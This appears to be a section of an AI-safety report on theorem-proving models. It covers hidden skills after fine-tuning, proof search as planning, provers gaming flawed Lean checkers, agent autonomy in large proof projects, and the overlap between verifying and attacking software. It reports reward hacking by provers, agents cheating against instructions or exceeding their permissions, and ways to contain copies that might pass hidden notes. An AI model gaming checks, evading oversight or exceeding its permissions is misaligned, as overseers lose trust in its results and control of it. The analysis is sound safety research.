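As in the proposed experiment on mathematics alone, researchers should score every model before and after fine-tuning it on the same few harmless examples, which should teach the form of the task without giving away any answers. Let P be the prover's score before this step, P* its score afterwards, and B* the starting model's score afterwards. Then

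unexpressed skill = P* − P

lost skill = B* − P*.

For tool use, the unexpressed part was about 79 points. The lost part was only about 6 points, assuming Qwen3-32B would still have scored 89.4 with the same examples.

The second number measures how specialization changed the model's ability outside proving. If it is large and stays large after thousands of examples, the training removed the ability, and the prover is narrower than the model it came from. If it is near zero, the prover is about as dangerous as its starting model, even if it looks harmless. If it is negative, training on proofs made the model better at something else. Repeating the test on increasingly skilled versions of the prover would show whether that benefit grows.

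Testing for factual knowledge requires a stricter version of the test, because fine-tuning can add new facts to a model as well as restore access to old ones. Researchers could randomly split a list of unrelated facts about computer networks, fine-tune the prover on one half and test it on the other. If its score on the second half rises sharply, the prover must already have contained those facts, since they couldn't be inferred from the first half.

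Every test should also include some trivial questions in the same format. If a model fails those, its score on the harder questions doesn't measure the ability being tested. The main tasks also shouldn't be too difficult for the starting model. If Qwen3-32B can't break into any of the practice computers, the prover's failure to do so wouldn't show that specialization had made it safer.

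## Whether searching for proofs is a form of planning

A prover that works on one theorem for days looks much like a planner. It tries a line of attack, drops it, breaks the problem into parts and moves on to whichever part seems most urgent. If this skill carries over to other problems, a superhuman prover might become a superhuman planner as soon as somebody gave it facts about the world. Researchers have described some provers' search methods in enough detail to compare proof search directly with planning.

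### A theorem as a tree of choices

A decision problem has states, actions and some measure of success. In a Lean proof, the state is the list of goals still to prove, with the assumptions available for each. Each tactic is an action, and the prover succeeds when no goals are left.

In a small example, a prover is given that p and q are true and must prove q ∧ (p ∨ r), which means that q is true and so is at least one of p and r. The search tree starts from this goal. One tactic splits it into two goals, q and p ∨ r. The first follows from the assumptions in a single step. For the second, the prover has to choose whether to prove p or r. If it chooses r, it gets stuck, because the assumptions give no information about r, and it has to go back and choose p, which follows from the assumptions.

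At p ∨ r, one successful branch is enough, and programmers call such a point an OR node. The split is an AND node, where every branch has to succeed, so a proof of q isn't enough while p ∨ r remains unproved.

Real theorems have far bigger trees. If there are 20 plausible tactics at each state and the proof takes 15 steps, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ sequences to try. A prover therefore needs to be good at estimating which tactics are promising and which states are close to a proof.

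### How AlphaProof searches

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that combines a neural network with a tree search based on AlphaZero's. The 3-billion-parameter network takes the current goals as input and outputs tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs.

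Each tactic subtracts one point, so a state that is T steps from a proof is worth −T. After a split, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. In the small theorem, q takes one step and p ∨ r takes two, so the state after the split is worth −2 and the whole theorem is worth −3. This rule favours even splits. Two goals of six steps each are worth −6, while a ten-step goal and a one-step goal are worth −10, although the second pair takes fewer steps in total.

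The search then has to decide where to look next. Leaving out some tuning, it picks the tactic a in state s with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the proof seems closer to finished. π is the network's initial preference for the tactic, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total number of tries for all tactics in that state, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried one tactic eight times and another once. The first has a Q of 0.39 and a π of 0.6, so its score is 0.59. The second has a Q of 0.5 and a π of 0.1, so its score is 0.65, and the search tries it next despite the network's low initial preference for it.

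At an AND node, the formula uses 1 − Q in place of Q, which sends the search to the part that looks hardest. A good project manager would make the same choice, because failure on any part makes work on the others useless.

### Practice on easier versions

Unlike a Go program, AlphaProof needed a supply of practice problems. Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 human-written proof steps. For the reinforcement learning, a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them. A scheduling program favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts and failed on others.

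AlphaProof continues to train while it attempts very hard problems. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and lemmas that might help, then builds on the most promising ones until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these variants and the original together. When it proves a variant, training makes it more likely to use the same steps again, so a method that works on an easy variant can help prove the original.

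The percentages below are for past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition. A TPU is Google's chip for AI.

| Computing power per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU days, with variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU days, with variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

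At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after practicing on variants of each for two to three days. A separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. As far as Hubert and colleagues knew, this was the first medal-level result by an AI. People had translated the problems into Lean, and Gemini had suggested 500 possible answers for each problem that required an answer. General-purpose models have since achieved much more, but AlphaProof is still an unusually well-documented case of a prover that searches.

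It also fits Gwern Branwen's prediction that strong systems would direct their own search and practice. But all of this happened inside a computer, and a general-purpose model wrote the practice problems.

Training also made AlphaProof less dependent on search. The final version solved about 30 per cent of the past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search per problem, while earlier versions solved fewer even with vastly more search. The network had apparently learned some of what previously had to be found by search. Switching off the tree search would therefore leave much of the skill intact.

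### What proof search leaves out

AlphaProof looks ahead, sets subgoals, estimates how much of the proof remains and abandons unpromising lines. Someone planning a burglary needs to do all of this too, but also faces difficulties that never come up in a proof.

For a planner in the world, the value of an action a in state s is

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over every possible outcome s′,

where P is the probability of each outcome and V is how good it would be. In a proof, each tactic has one outcome, which Lean works out exactly. AlphaProof never has to estimate P. For the burglar, estimating P is most of the work, because it depends on how locks, alarms and neighbours behave. Neighbours may also change their behaviour if they guess what the burglar is planning. A lemma never does this.

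A prover can also undo any step. Hubert and colleagues compare proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment. AlphaProof saves the states it has visited and never commits to a step until it has a complete proof. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, and any failure ends the plan, it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. If the planner can instead repeat failed steps without penalty, it will eventually succeed, after an average of about 22 attempts at individual steps. AlphaProof's training therefore doesn't reward it for being cautious, or for gathering information before doing something irreversible.

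Finally, AlphaProof's actions only change the proof, and its estimates of difficulty apply only to Lean goals. The search formula is general, and researchers have used relatives of AlphaZero to find faster sorting methods and to control quantum systems, but each task required a new environment and new training. These examples show that the method can be reused, not that a network trained on proofs can plan in other domains. Since the method is public, someone who wants to build a dangerous planner can already use it without a prover.

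Provers that plan in ordinary language are a harder case. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, built a search tree from plans written in English. A language model suggests subgoals, writes Lean proofs based on them and rates how promising each subgoal is. With 32 attempts per problem, a small version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 26 of 659 Putnam problems using the search, up from 18 without it. On easier competition problems the benefit was small. Having the model suggest all its subgoals in one round instead of four, with the same number of attempts, lowered its score only from 84.2 to 82.1 per cent.

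*LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) goes further and has a general-purpose model plan a proof and write its Lean code in separate roles. A model that can write such plans in English and knows about people might use the same ability to plan a fraud. The modest gains on planning puzzles after training in mathematics are consistent with this but weak evidence for it, because those puzzles, like formal proofs, have fully stated rules.

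### Credit for whatever passes

A prover's environment is software, although the comparison so far has treated it as pure mathematics, and training rewards whatever that software accepts. If the software has a flaw, training also rewards exploiting it, and finding such a loophole is much closer to dangerous planning than finding a lemma is.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) puts this in terms of probabilities. Let p_G be the probability that a model produces a correct answer that the checker accepts, and p_H the probability that it produces a wrong one that the checker accepts because of a flaw. The expected reward is

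p = p_G + p_H,

and it doesn't depend on how p divides between the two. Suppose training moves p_G from 30 to 28 per cent and p_H from 1 to 10 per cent. The reward rises from 31 to 38 per cent while the model gets worse at mathematics, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from about 3 to 26 per cent.

A reward for short proofs could make this worse. If each step earned a reward of −1 and a flaw let a prover close any goal in three steps, every theorem, including the Riemann hypothesis, would be worth at least −3. AlphaProof's estimates of difficulty would then lead the search towards the flaw from almost anywhere.

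*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a family of provers that received a reward of 1 for each proof that passed verification and 0 for any other. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, apparently solved 13 Putnam problems that the largest, with 671 billion, had not. Its proofs often used a technique that was absent from the larger model's, and DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a skill the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning. But Vamshi and Yang recount that the researchers also linked the technique to a flaw in the software around Lean that let some incomplete proofs pass as complete. This makes the discovery look much less impressive, though it doesn't establish that all 13 proofs were invalid.

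Vamshi and Yang then checked every proof that three provers had produced in their own experiments for hidden, unproved assumptions. All the proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover passed, but the small DeepSeek model's results on the 659 Putnam problems changed a lot.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the check | Solved after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree search | 32 | 13 | 9 |
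| No tree search | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31 and 44 per cent of the apparent successes were false. Tree search produced more false proofs as well as more real ones. Vamshi and Yang think the search may only have given the model more opportunities to repeat a habit it already had. That is a reasonable reading, but a search that treats each accepted proof as a sign of progress will also return to branches where false proofs were accepted.

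### Luck or cunning

The DeepSeek model probably didn't know that it was cheating. With 1,024 attempts per Putnam problem, it got credit for 23 problems when it wrote proofs without first reasoning in words, and for only 11 when it reasoned first, although reasoning improved its scores on other tests. On one set of 200 physics problems, the model tried a similar trick on just one, and Lean rejected every attempt. Vamshi and Yang suggest that it didn't know the physics library well enough to construct the rest of the proof. A system that understood why the trick worked could probably have adapted it.

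A simpler explanation is that the model happened to produce a pattern that passed, and training made the pattern more common. This selection requires no understanding of the checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives a clearer example from informal mathematics, where a small language model graded the answers. After about 450 rounds of training, the grader's rewards no longer matched those of a stronger model used as a reference. Most of the answers that fooled the grader were single symbols or meaningless text, which do not look planned. When a grader with fixed rules supplied the rewards, they stayed close to those of the reference model.

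However, a false proof undermines a safety guarantee just as much whether the prover found it by chance or deliberately. If one attempt in a billion happened to exploit a flaw, a prover that made a billion attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and the reward would then make the exploit more common. The chance per attempt may be far lower for the Lean kernel bugs of 2026, which took deliberately constructed input.

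### Rechecking with an independent checker

Hubert and colleagues let AlphaProof work on one part of a proof at a time by having their software temporarily treat the other parts as already proved. A prover that could keep such an assumption in its finished proof could prove anything, so they restricted access to these assumptions, ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean, and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms.

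This catches flaws in the training software but not in Lean's kernel. Vamshi and Yang's check, which relied on Lean's own report of the assumptions in a proof, has the same limitation. Detecting a kernel bug takes a second kernel, and Lean (2026) lists several, written in different programming languages. According to Lean's release notes, some kernel bugs got past the recommended procedure unless users had added an external checker such as nanoda, which is written in Rust.

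The number of checkers can give a false sense of security. One on the list, lean4lean, is a direct adaptation of the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, according to its description on Lean's site. It has a different advantage in that its developers are proving parts of it correct. *Lean4Lean* reports that this work has already uncovered one soundness bug.

Using two proof checkers with unrelated bugs protects less against a determined search for a bad proof than against accidents. If each checker accepts one bad proof in 1,000 and their flaws are unrelated, both will accept only about one in a million of the bad proofs that arise by chance. But someone searching for a bad proof that both accept needs only one, and Ramana Kumar found one in July, a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which is a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. According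 to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the outside checker that accepted it was a week-old version of nanoda. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, so switching assistants wouldn't solve the problem.

Developers should keep at least one checker out of training altogether. If a prover's reward depends on two checkers, training will reinforce wrong proofs that pass both, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that a proof is correct. A checker that has never influenced the reward doesn't have this problem. Developers can also mix some statements they know to be false into the training problems, because an accepted proof of any of them reveals a flaw, whatever caused it.

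In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks but could do so more often in the future. He wrote this before the kernel bugs of 2026, and provers have become much stronger since.

### The environment around the search

Search involves lookahead, subgoals, estimates of difficulty and the ability to drop a bad idea, so any strong prover will probably have these in some form. Uncertainty, other people and irreversible consequences come from the environment, and a prover connected only to Lean gets no practice at dealing with them. Exploiting flaws depends on both optimization, which pushes a system toward exploiting them, and the environment, which determines which flaws it can reach.

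*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) shows what AI agents can do in a larger environment. In some of its cases, an agent passed a test without meeting the requirements, but the evidence suggested only that the test was too weak. In another, an agent on a programming task downloaded the exact original test file from a public website. This looks much more deliberate than what the DeepSeek model did, and it required internet access and the knowledge that software projects publish their files.

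A prover that can use only Lean tactics cannot act outside the proof, however well it searches. If it could also access files, run code and message people, it would have many more possible actions, and how it used them would depend partly on its existing knowledge of the world. AlphaProof's training data included a great deal of code, but Hubert and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

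## How much autonomy large proof projects require

In a large proof project, developers have reasons to let a prover do more than apply Lean tactics, because someone also has to find out what the library already contains, keep many files consistent and decide which lemmas to try next. A prover that did all of this alone for days would show sustained autonomous action, one of the five dangerous capabilities.

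### From one theorem to a project

When a prover is given a single theorem, the goal is fixed and the checker shows whether the prover has reached it. A project also has a final theorem, but most of the statements leading up to it haven't been written yet. The prover may spend hours on a lemma that turns out to be useless, or improve a definition and break the proofs in twenty other files.

| Task | Internet access | Code execution | Memory | Communication |
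|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a library | No, if the machine holds a copy | A search program | No | No |
| Editing many files | No | Lean has to compile them | The files are enough | Only if several copies edit at once |
| Inventing lemmas | No, though published papers help | Useful for trying examples | A record of failed ideas | No |
| Repairing breakage | Only to keep up with a changing library | Lean has to recompile | Recent errors | No |
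| Dividing work | No | No | A list of open goals | Yes, unless a person or a simple program hands out goals |
| Deciding when to stop | No | Only the checker | A count of attempts | A final report |

None of these tasks inherently requires access to the live internet. Code execution is harder to avoid, because Lean is a programming language and a proof file can contain programs that Lean runs while compiling it. A prover that can write whole Lean files can therefore run code, unless its developers restrict the commands it can use.

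### General-purpose models with Lean tools

Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026), in *Ax-Prover*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a set of Lean tools without training it to prove theorems. The model plays three roles. An Orchestrator passes on the task and any feedback, a Prover writes the proof, and a Verifier compiles it and reports errors. The Prover sketches the argument in English, turns each step into a Lean statement with the placeholder `sorry` for a proof, and then replaces the placeholders one at a time, checking each new proof before moving on. The system stops when the Verifier confirms that the proof is complete or when the run reaches a limit, which in most of the experiments was 200 calls to the model or 25 minutes.

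Ax-Prover proved 64 of 100 theorems in abstract algebra, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone proved 8 and the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 24. On the harder of two sets of quantum theory problems, Ax-Prover scored 92 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18 per cent and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 48 per cent. These comparisons overstate the benefit of Ax-Prover's tools, because the other two models had to write each proof in one attempt, without seeing any error messages. On the Putnam problems, a version of Ax-Prover with a newer Claude model solved 92 of 660. Hilbert, a system that combines a general-purpose model with specialized provers, solved 462 but used far more computing power.

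A prover's tool use helps show how much access it needs. On 100 hard competition problems, Ax-Prover made about 101 tool calls per problem. Two-thirds of them edited a file or checked it for errors. Only about ten per problem used search engines outside the machine, and those search Lean's library, Mathlib, which developers could store locally.

Ax-Prover also helped a cryptographer verify a published result, producing about 2,000 lines of Lean in two working days. It exposed a gap in the original argument, which took the minimum of sets that could be empty. But the cryptographer supplied much of the direction. Breen and colleagues had not yet added parallel agents or long-term memory, which a larger project would probably use.

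LAMP, Srinivasan and Patawar's system that separates planning from writing Lean, proves theorems about patterns in sequences of symbols, a subject Mathlib doesn't cover. An ordinary program runs the project. It puts the relevant library files in the model's prompt and has a Planner write a strategy in English. A Builder then gets three attempts to turn the strategy into Lean. If all three fail, the Planner receives a summary of the failures and writes a new strategy, up to three strategies in total. The table gives the number of theorems solved with the model Kimi K2.6.

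| Set-up | All 90 theorems | 17 hard theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87 | 15 |
| Without the search and inspection tools | 76 | 8 |
| Without the Planner | 77 | 10 |
| The model without agents | 53 | Not reported |

Three specialized provers that received the same background information solved 8, 3 and 1.

The version without tools still had the library files, nine attempts and the checker's error messages. It solved 23 more theorems than the model alone, and adding the tools raised the total by only 11 more. Retrying with feedback seems to account for more of the improvement than the tools do, although the tools nearly doubled the number of hard theorems solved. These are single runs, so a difference of a few theorems could be chance.

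Srinivasan and Patawar removed all the tools together, so the loss could come from removing the Mathlib search, the display of what remains to be proved, or a specially written guide to the subject. Removing them one at a time would be a better experiment. Breen and colleagues didn't remove tools separately either, so nobody can tell from these systems which tools a prover needs most.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

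OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem was much larger. The problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It then set the model to work on all the problems that were still open.

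OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. The agents could run code and read saved copies of web pages. The Navier–Stokes problem has four official versions. Versions A and B require a proof that the fluid always stays smooth, while C and D require a case in which it doesn't. OpenAI assigned these two kinds of problem to separate groups.

Some agents also worked on easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and solved it. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, the researchers switched the agents to a version of the model with more training.

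The researchers encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used the coding assistant Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that succeeded had these shared ideas and about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

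While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, or roughly one message per 48,000 tokens. This suggests that they did a lot of work between messages. If the 10,000 agents sent all the messages and ran throughout, they averaged about three messages an hour each.

The project was highly autonomous, but people made many of its largest decisions. They chose the problem, moved computing power and passed ideas between groups. The best evidence of how well the agents could plan a project themselves would be how they divided the work within a group, which OpenAI has not explained.

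The agents also built on human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their construction needed an outside force on the fluid. That force wasn't smooth enough for the official problem, and the AI made it smooth. Access to published papers may therefore have mattered a lot, but an archive containing only mathematics could have supplied them.

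OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents generated on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

The Lean version may have saved even more labour than the original proof. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalize a page of an undergraduate textbook. He supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper would take

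40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours.

The factor of 20 is a guess, and the machine's 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many agents may have been working. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, few organisations would pay people to do this.

It is unclear whether the Navier–Stokes discovery needed 10,000 agents, because OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller group. Other hard problems took much less. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one shot. Willison reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that an internal version of Astra later solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, though OpenAI didn't disclose how many attempts at that price had failed. For the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems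 faster than they can* (2026). These cases suggest that important mathematics doesn't always require a huge autonomous project, but they don't show that the Navier–Stokes result could have been reached without one.

### What mathematicians have accepted

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". OpenAI also published the Lean code, so anyone can check it by machine, but the written proof has weaker support.

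In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (October 2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof doesn't follow the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean version needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They accept that the code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they want it to go through normal peer review.

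Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported in November that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models might have found two distinct proofs.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted the result when International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* appeared in September, and OpenAI says it won't claim the money. In late November, Hindustan Times still counted only one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, as solved. It also reported on a new paper by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, which claims that a fluid can break down with no outside force. That would be a different theorem from OpenAI's, in which the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. Nobody outside the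 team had reported checking the new claim.

The mismatch between OpenAI's paper and its code is also evidence of how much autonomy the Lean stage involved. Astra had a complete written argument, yet the code departs from it in places, so formalizing a proof can require new mathematics as well as translation. Bastounis and colleagues saw the same behavior on a much smaller problem. They gave Astra a false proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for that argument in Lean. Astra corrected the factors and returned a correct proof. Such repairs are useful, but they mean that users can't assume the prover formalized the argument they gave it.

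### Granted and learned autonomy

The software around a model limits its autonomy by fixing which tools it can use, how long it can run and which other agents it can contact. Autonomy is also a skill, and some models are much better than others at following a long plan or recognizing a dead end without human direction. Removing tools tightens the software's limits but doesn't remove the skill.

LAMP gives a rough way to tell them apart, because Srinivasan and Patawar ran the same software with three models. Kimi K2.6 solved 87 of the 90 theorems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 80 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 62. All three had the same tools and limits, so the differences must be mostly due to the models. Some of the difference comes from knowledge of Lean, since several of DeepSeek's failures were errors in the code. The ranking changed on 32 competition problems, where Kimi solved 31, DeepSeek 18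 and Claude 11. Skill at running a proof attempt therefore depends a lot on the subject and may not carry over to other kinds of project.

One of LAMP's 90 theorems was false by mistake. The software gave all three models the same number of attempts, but only Kimi's Planner identified the error and refused to write a proof.

A strong model that works without tools may therefore need only one software change to work with them. The specialized prover regained tool use after 100 examples, so a model that seems to have lost this skill may still have it. A model may also do more than its developers meant to allow, as OpenAI's agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

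Developers can do more to limit a model's skill at managing proof projects during training. Running a project doesn't change the model's parameters, but training on records of successful projects would probably make it better at managing the next one. Developers who wanted to avoid this could train a prover only on single theorems and leave the management to people or simple programs. They would still have to start from a model with little of this skill, which rules out most general-purpose models that companies now sell.

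### A proof project on a closed machine

Most of the tasks in a proof project would fit on a machine with no network connection. It would hold the prover, Lean, a fixed copy of Mathlib and a local search program. An ordinary program could manage the project much as LAMP's does:

1. One copy of the prover splits the main theorem into lemmas and writes them as Lean statements.
2. The program checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas, then gives each lemma to a fresh copy with a fixed time limit.
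3. The program stores the lemmas that the checker accepts and returns the failures for another split.
4. When nothing remains open, people take the finished proof to another machine and check it again.

The copies would communicate only through statements and proofs. The program could rename lemmas and delete comments to make it harder for the copies to pass notes, although a capable system could still hide some information in its choice of statements. It could also limit the prover to approved tactics, so that a proof file couldn't contain other programs. These limits are safer than instructions, which agents may disobey. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* mentions a DeepMind test with 100 agents and 71 formal conjectures, in which 14 per cent of the agents cheated after DeepMind had told them not to.

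The loss in proving ability might be modest, because the machine could keep local versions of all LAMP's tools. If developers also left out those tools, the results on hard theorems suggest that the success rate would fall from 15 in 17 to 8 in 17. The average number of tries per theorem would then rise from about 1.1 to 2.1, assuming that repeated tries are independent. In practice, the prover might never prove some theorems, however often it tried.

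Hardware for a closed machine would cost more, because the language model's parameters would have to be on site. Ax-Prover and LAMP can run on a laptop because they reach their models over the internet. Breen and colleagues used eight of Nvidia's H200 chips just to run DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and ten thousand agents would need a closed data centre. Only the developer of a leading commercial model has its parameters.

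People could also divide the work themselves, so that no copy of the prover ever saw the whole project. Breen and colleagues describe a project in which the company Math Inc. produced more than 25,000 lines of Lean on the prime number theorem over several weeks. Researchers wrote detailed blueprints for the company's AI agent to follow. Needing a few weeks of expert time would matter little for a proof about a power grid, but it would seriously hold back a company that wanted thousands of proofs a day.

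Discovery would be harder to confine than formalization. The Navier–Stokes agents used saved web pages and ran code while looking for an argument, and nobody has tested how they would have done with only mathematical papers and a restricted calculator. Proofs about software usually start from a written specification and an existing program, so they may resemble the Lean stage more than the search for a new idea. The closed design suits these proofs better than it suits discovery, if the prover doesn't have to rewrite the program to prove it safe.

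## Whether verifying software can be separated from attacking it

A prover used to check whether a program is safe will sometimes show that it isn't. In doing so, it may reveal an input that makes the program fail, which is what an attacker wants to find.

### Proofs and counterexamples

A proof of safety shows that no input breaks a given property of a program, and a counterexample is an input that breaks it. A serious attempt at a proof will often produce a counterexample if one exists.

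Many programs number their messages and start again at 0 when the numbers run out. With 8 bits, the numbers go from 0 to 255. A program can work out which of two messages came first by subtracting one number from the other, wrapping the result into the same range and reading it as a signed value, so that 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1. Number a precedes b if the signed value of a − b is negative. This works well across restarts. For instance, 250 precedes 5, because 250 − 5 = 245, which stands for −11.

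Suppose a developer asks for a proof that this order is consistent, meaning that whenever a precedes b and b precedes c, a also precedes c. Let d be the number of steps forward from a to b, and e the number from b to c. By the rule, a precedes b exactly when

1 ≤ d ≤ 128,

and b precedes c exactly when e is in the same range. The prover then has to show that d + e is in that range too. It can't, because d and e could both be 100. Starting from 0, that gives the numbers 0, 100 and 200. Both 0 − 100 and 100 − 200 equal −100, so 0 precedes 100 and 100 precedes 200. But 0 − 200 wraps round to 56, which is positive, so 0 does not precede 200.

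The failed proof also shows that the order breaks down whenever d + e is more than 128, but never if all the numbers in use fall within 128 consecutive values. A developer could add the second condition and finish the proof. Someone who tested the program only with realistic messages, whose numbers are close together, would never see a problem.

A 32-bit version of this comparison was part of a real flaw, now patched, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the flaw 27 years after it first appeared. The comparison worked for genuine message numbers, which were always close enough together. But because a check was missing, the program also accepted numbers that were too far apart, which let an outsider crash the machine. Anyone verifying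 the code would have had to prove that the numbers stayed close together, and could not have done so without the missing check.

A proof can fail even when the program is correct, because the program may be too difficult for the prover. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can settle every question about how programs behave.

Offering a service that returns proofs but never counterexamples wouldn't separate verification from flaw-finding very well, because users could find a flaw by seeing which proofs the service fails to return. Suppose a program takes a number from 0 to 255, and exactly one number makes it fail. A user asks for a proof that no number from 0 to 127 causes a failure. If the service returns one, the bad number must be in the upper half, and if it doesn't, the bad number is probably in the lower half. By halving the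 remaining range each time, the user can find the number in eight questions, and a 64-bit input would take only 64. The method depends on the prover rarely missing a proof that exists, so it works better with a stronger prover.

### From a flaw to a working attack

Proving code correct and finding flaws in it are therefore very hard to separate. Turning a flaw into a working attack is a third skill that resembles proving much less than finding flaws does.

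*Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a "proof of vulnerability" from a "proof of exploitability". The first is a test that shows a program, run in isolation, breaking a security rule. The second shows an attacker gaining some ability on a deployed system, such as reading its files or getting past its login. Neither is a proof in Lean's sense. A proof of exploitability is harder to produce because the system may have other defences and some flaws are too small to be useful alone. An attacker needs to know what those defences are and how real machines are set up, and can't deduce this from the program's code. A prover given only a formal model of one program would lack most of this information.

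Language models can also know about an attack without being able to carry it out. *POMA* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 passed 17 of 55 tasks when it had to formulate a strategy and none when it had to implement one. Supplying verified facts, reference strategies and partial code made almost no consistent difference.

Finding a flaw also has more than one part. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received the one file containing a known flaw, so they didn't have to search a large project for it. The models tested still had difficulty with the OpenBSD flaw, although the arithmetic behind it takes only a few lines. They probably struggled to realize that the distance between the numbers mattered. A prover doesn't have to realize this if somebody has already written the condition into the specification.

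Skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at verifying software. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the leading provers solve more than 90 per cent of the competition problems in MiniF2F. But on a benchmark of more than 12,000 verified-programming problems, the reported pass rate in Lean was only 27 per cent when the benchmark was released. That figure has probably risen since. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares the same classical algorithms in three verification languages and finds that models do best in Dafny, where automatic solvers find much of the proof, whereas in Lean the model has to find more of it itself.

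### Mythos Preview's exploits

The best-known evidence on the third skill comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to do something the system should prevent. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A later model, Mythos Preview, produced working exploits 181 times when they turned the experiment into a benchmark. Firefox's developers had already patched these flaws in the next version.

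The test was easier than attacking a complete browser because it left out defences such as the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. However, Carlini and colleagues report that in one case Mythos Preview combined four flaws to get through a browser's defences, including its sandbox.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used two academic benchmarks of patched flaws. ExploitBench covers the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, and ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

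| Test | Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs, about 7,000 entry points | Full control of a program | 0 | 10 |
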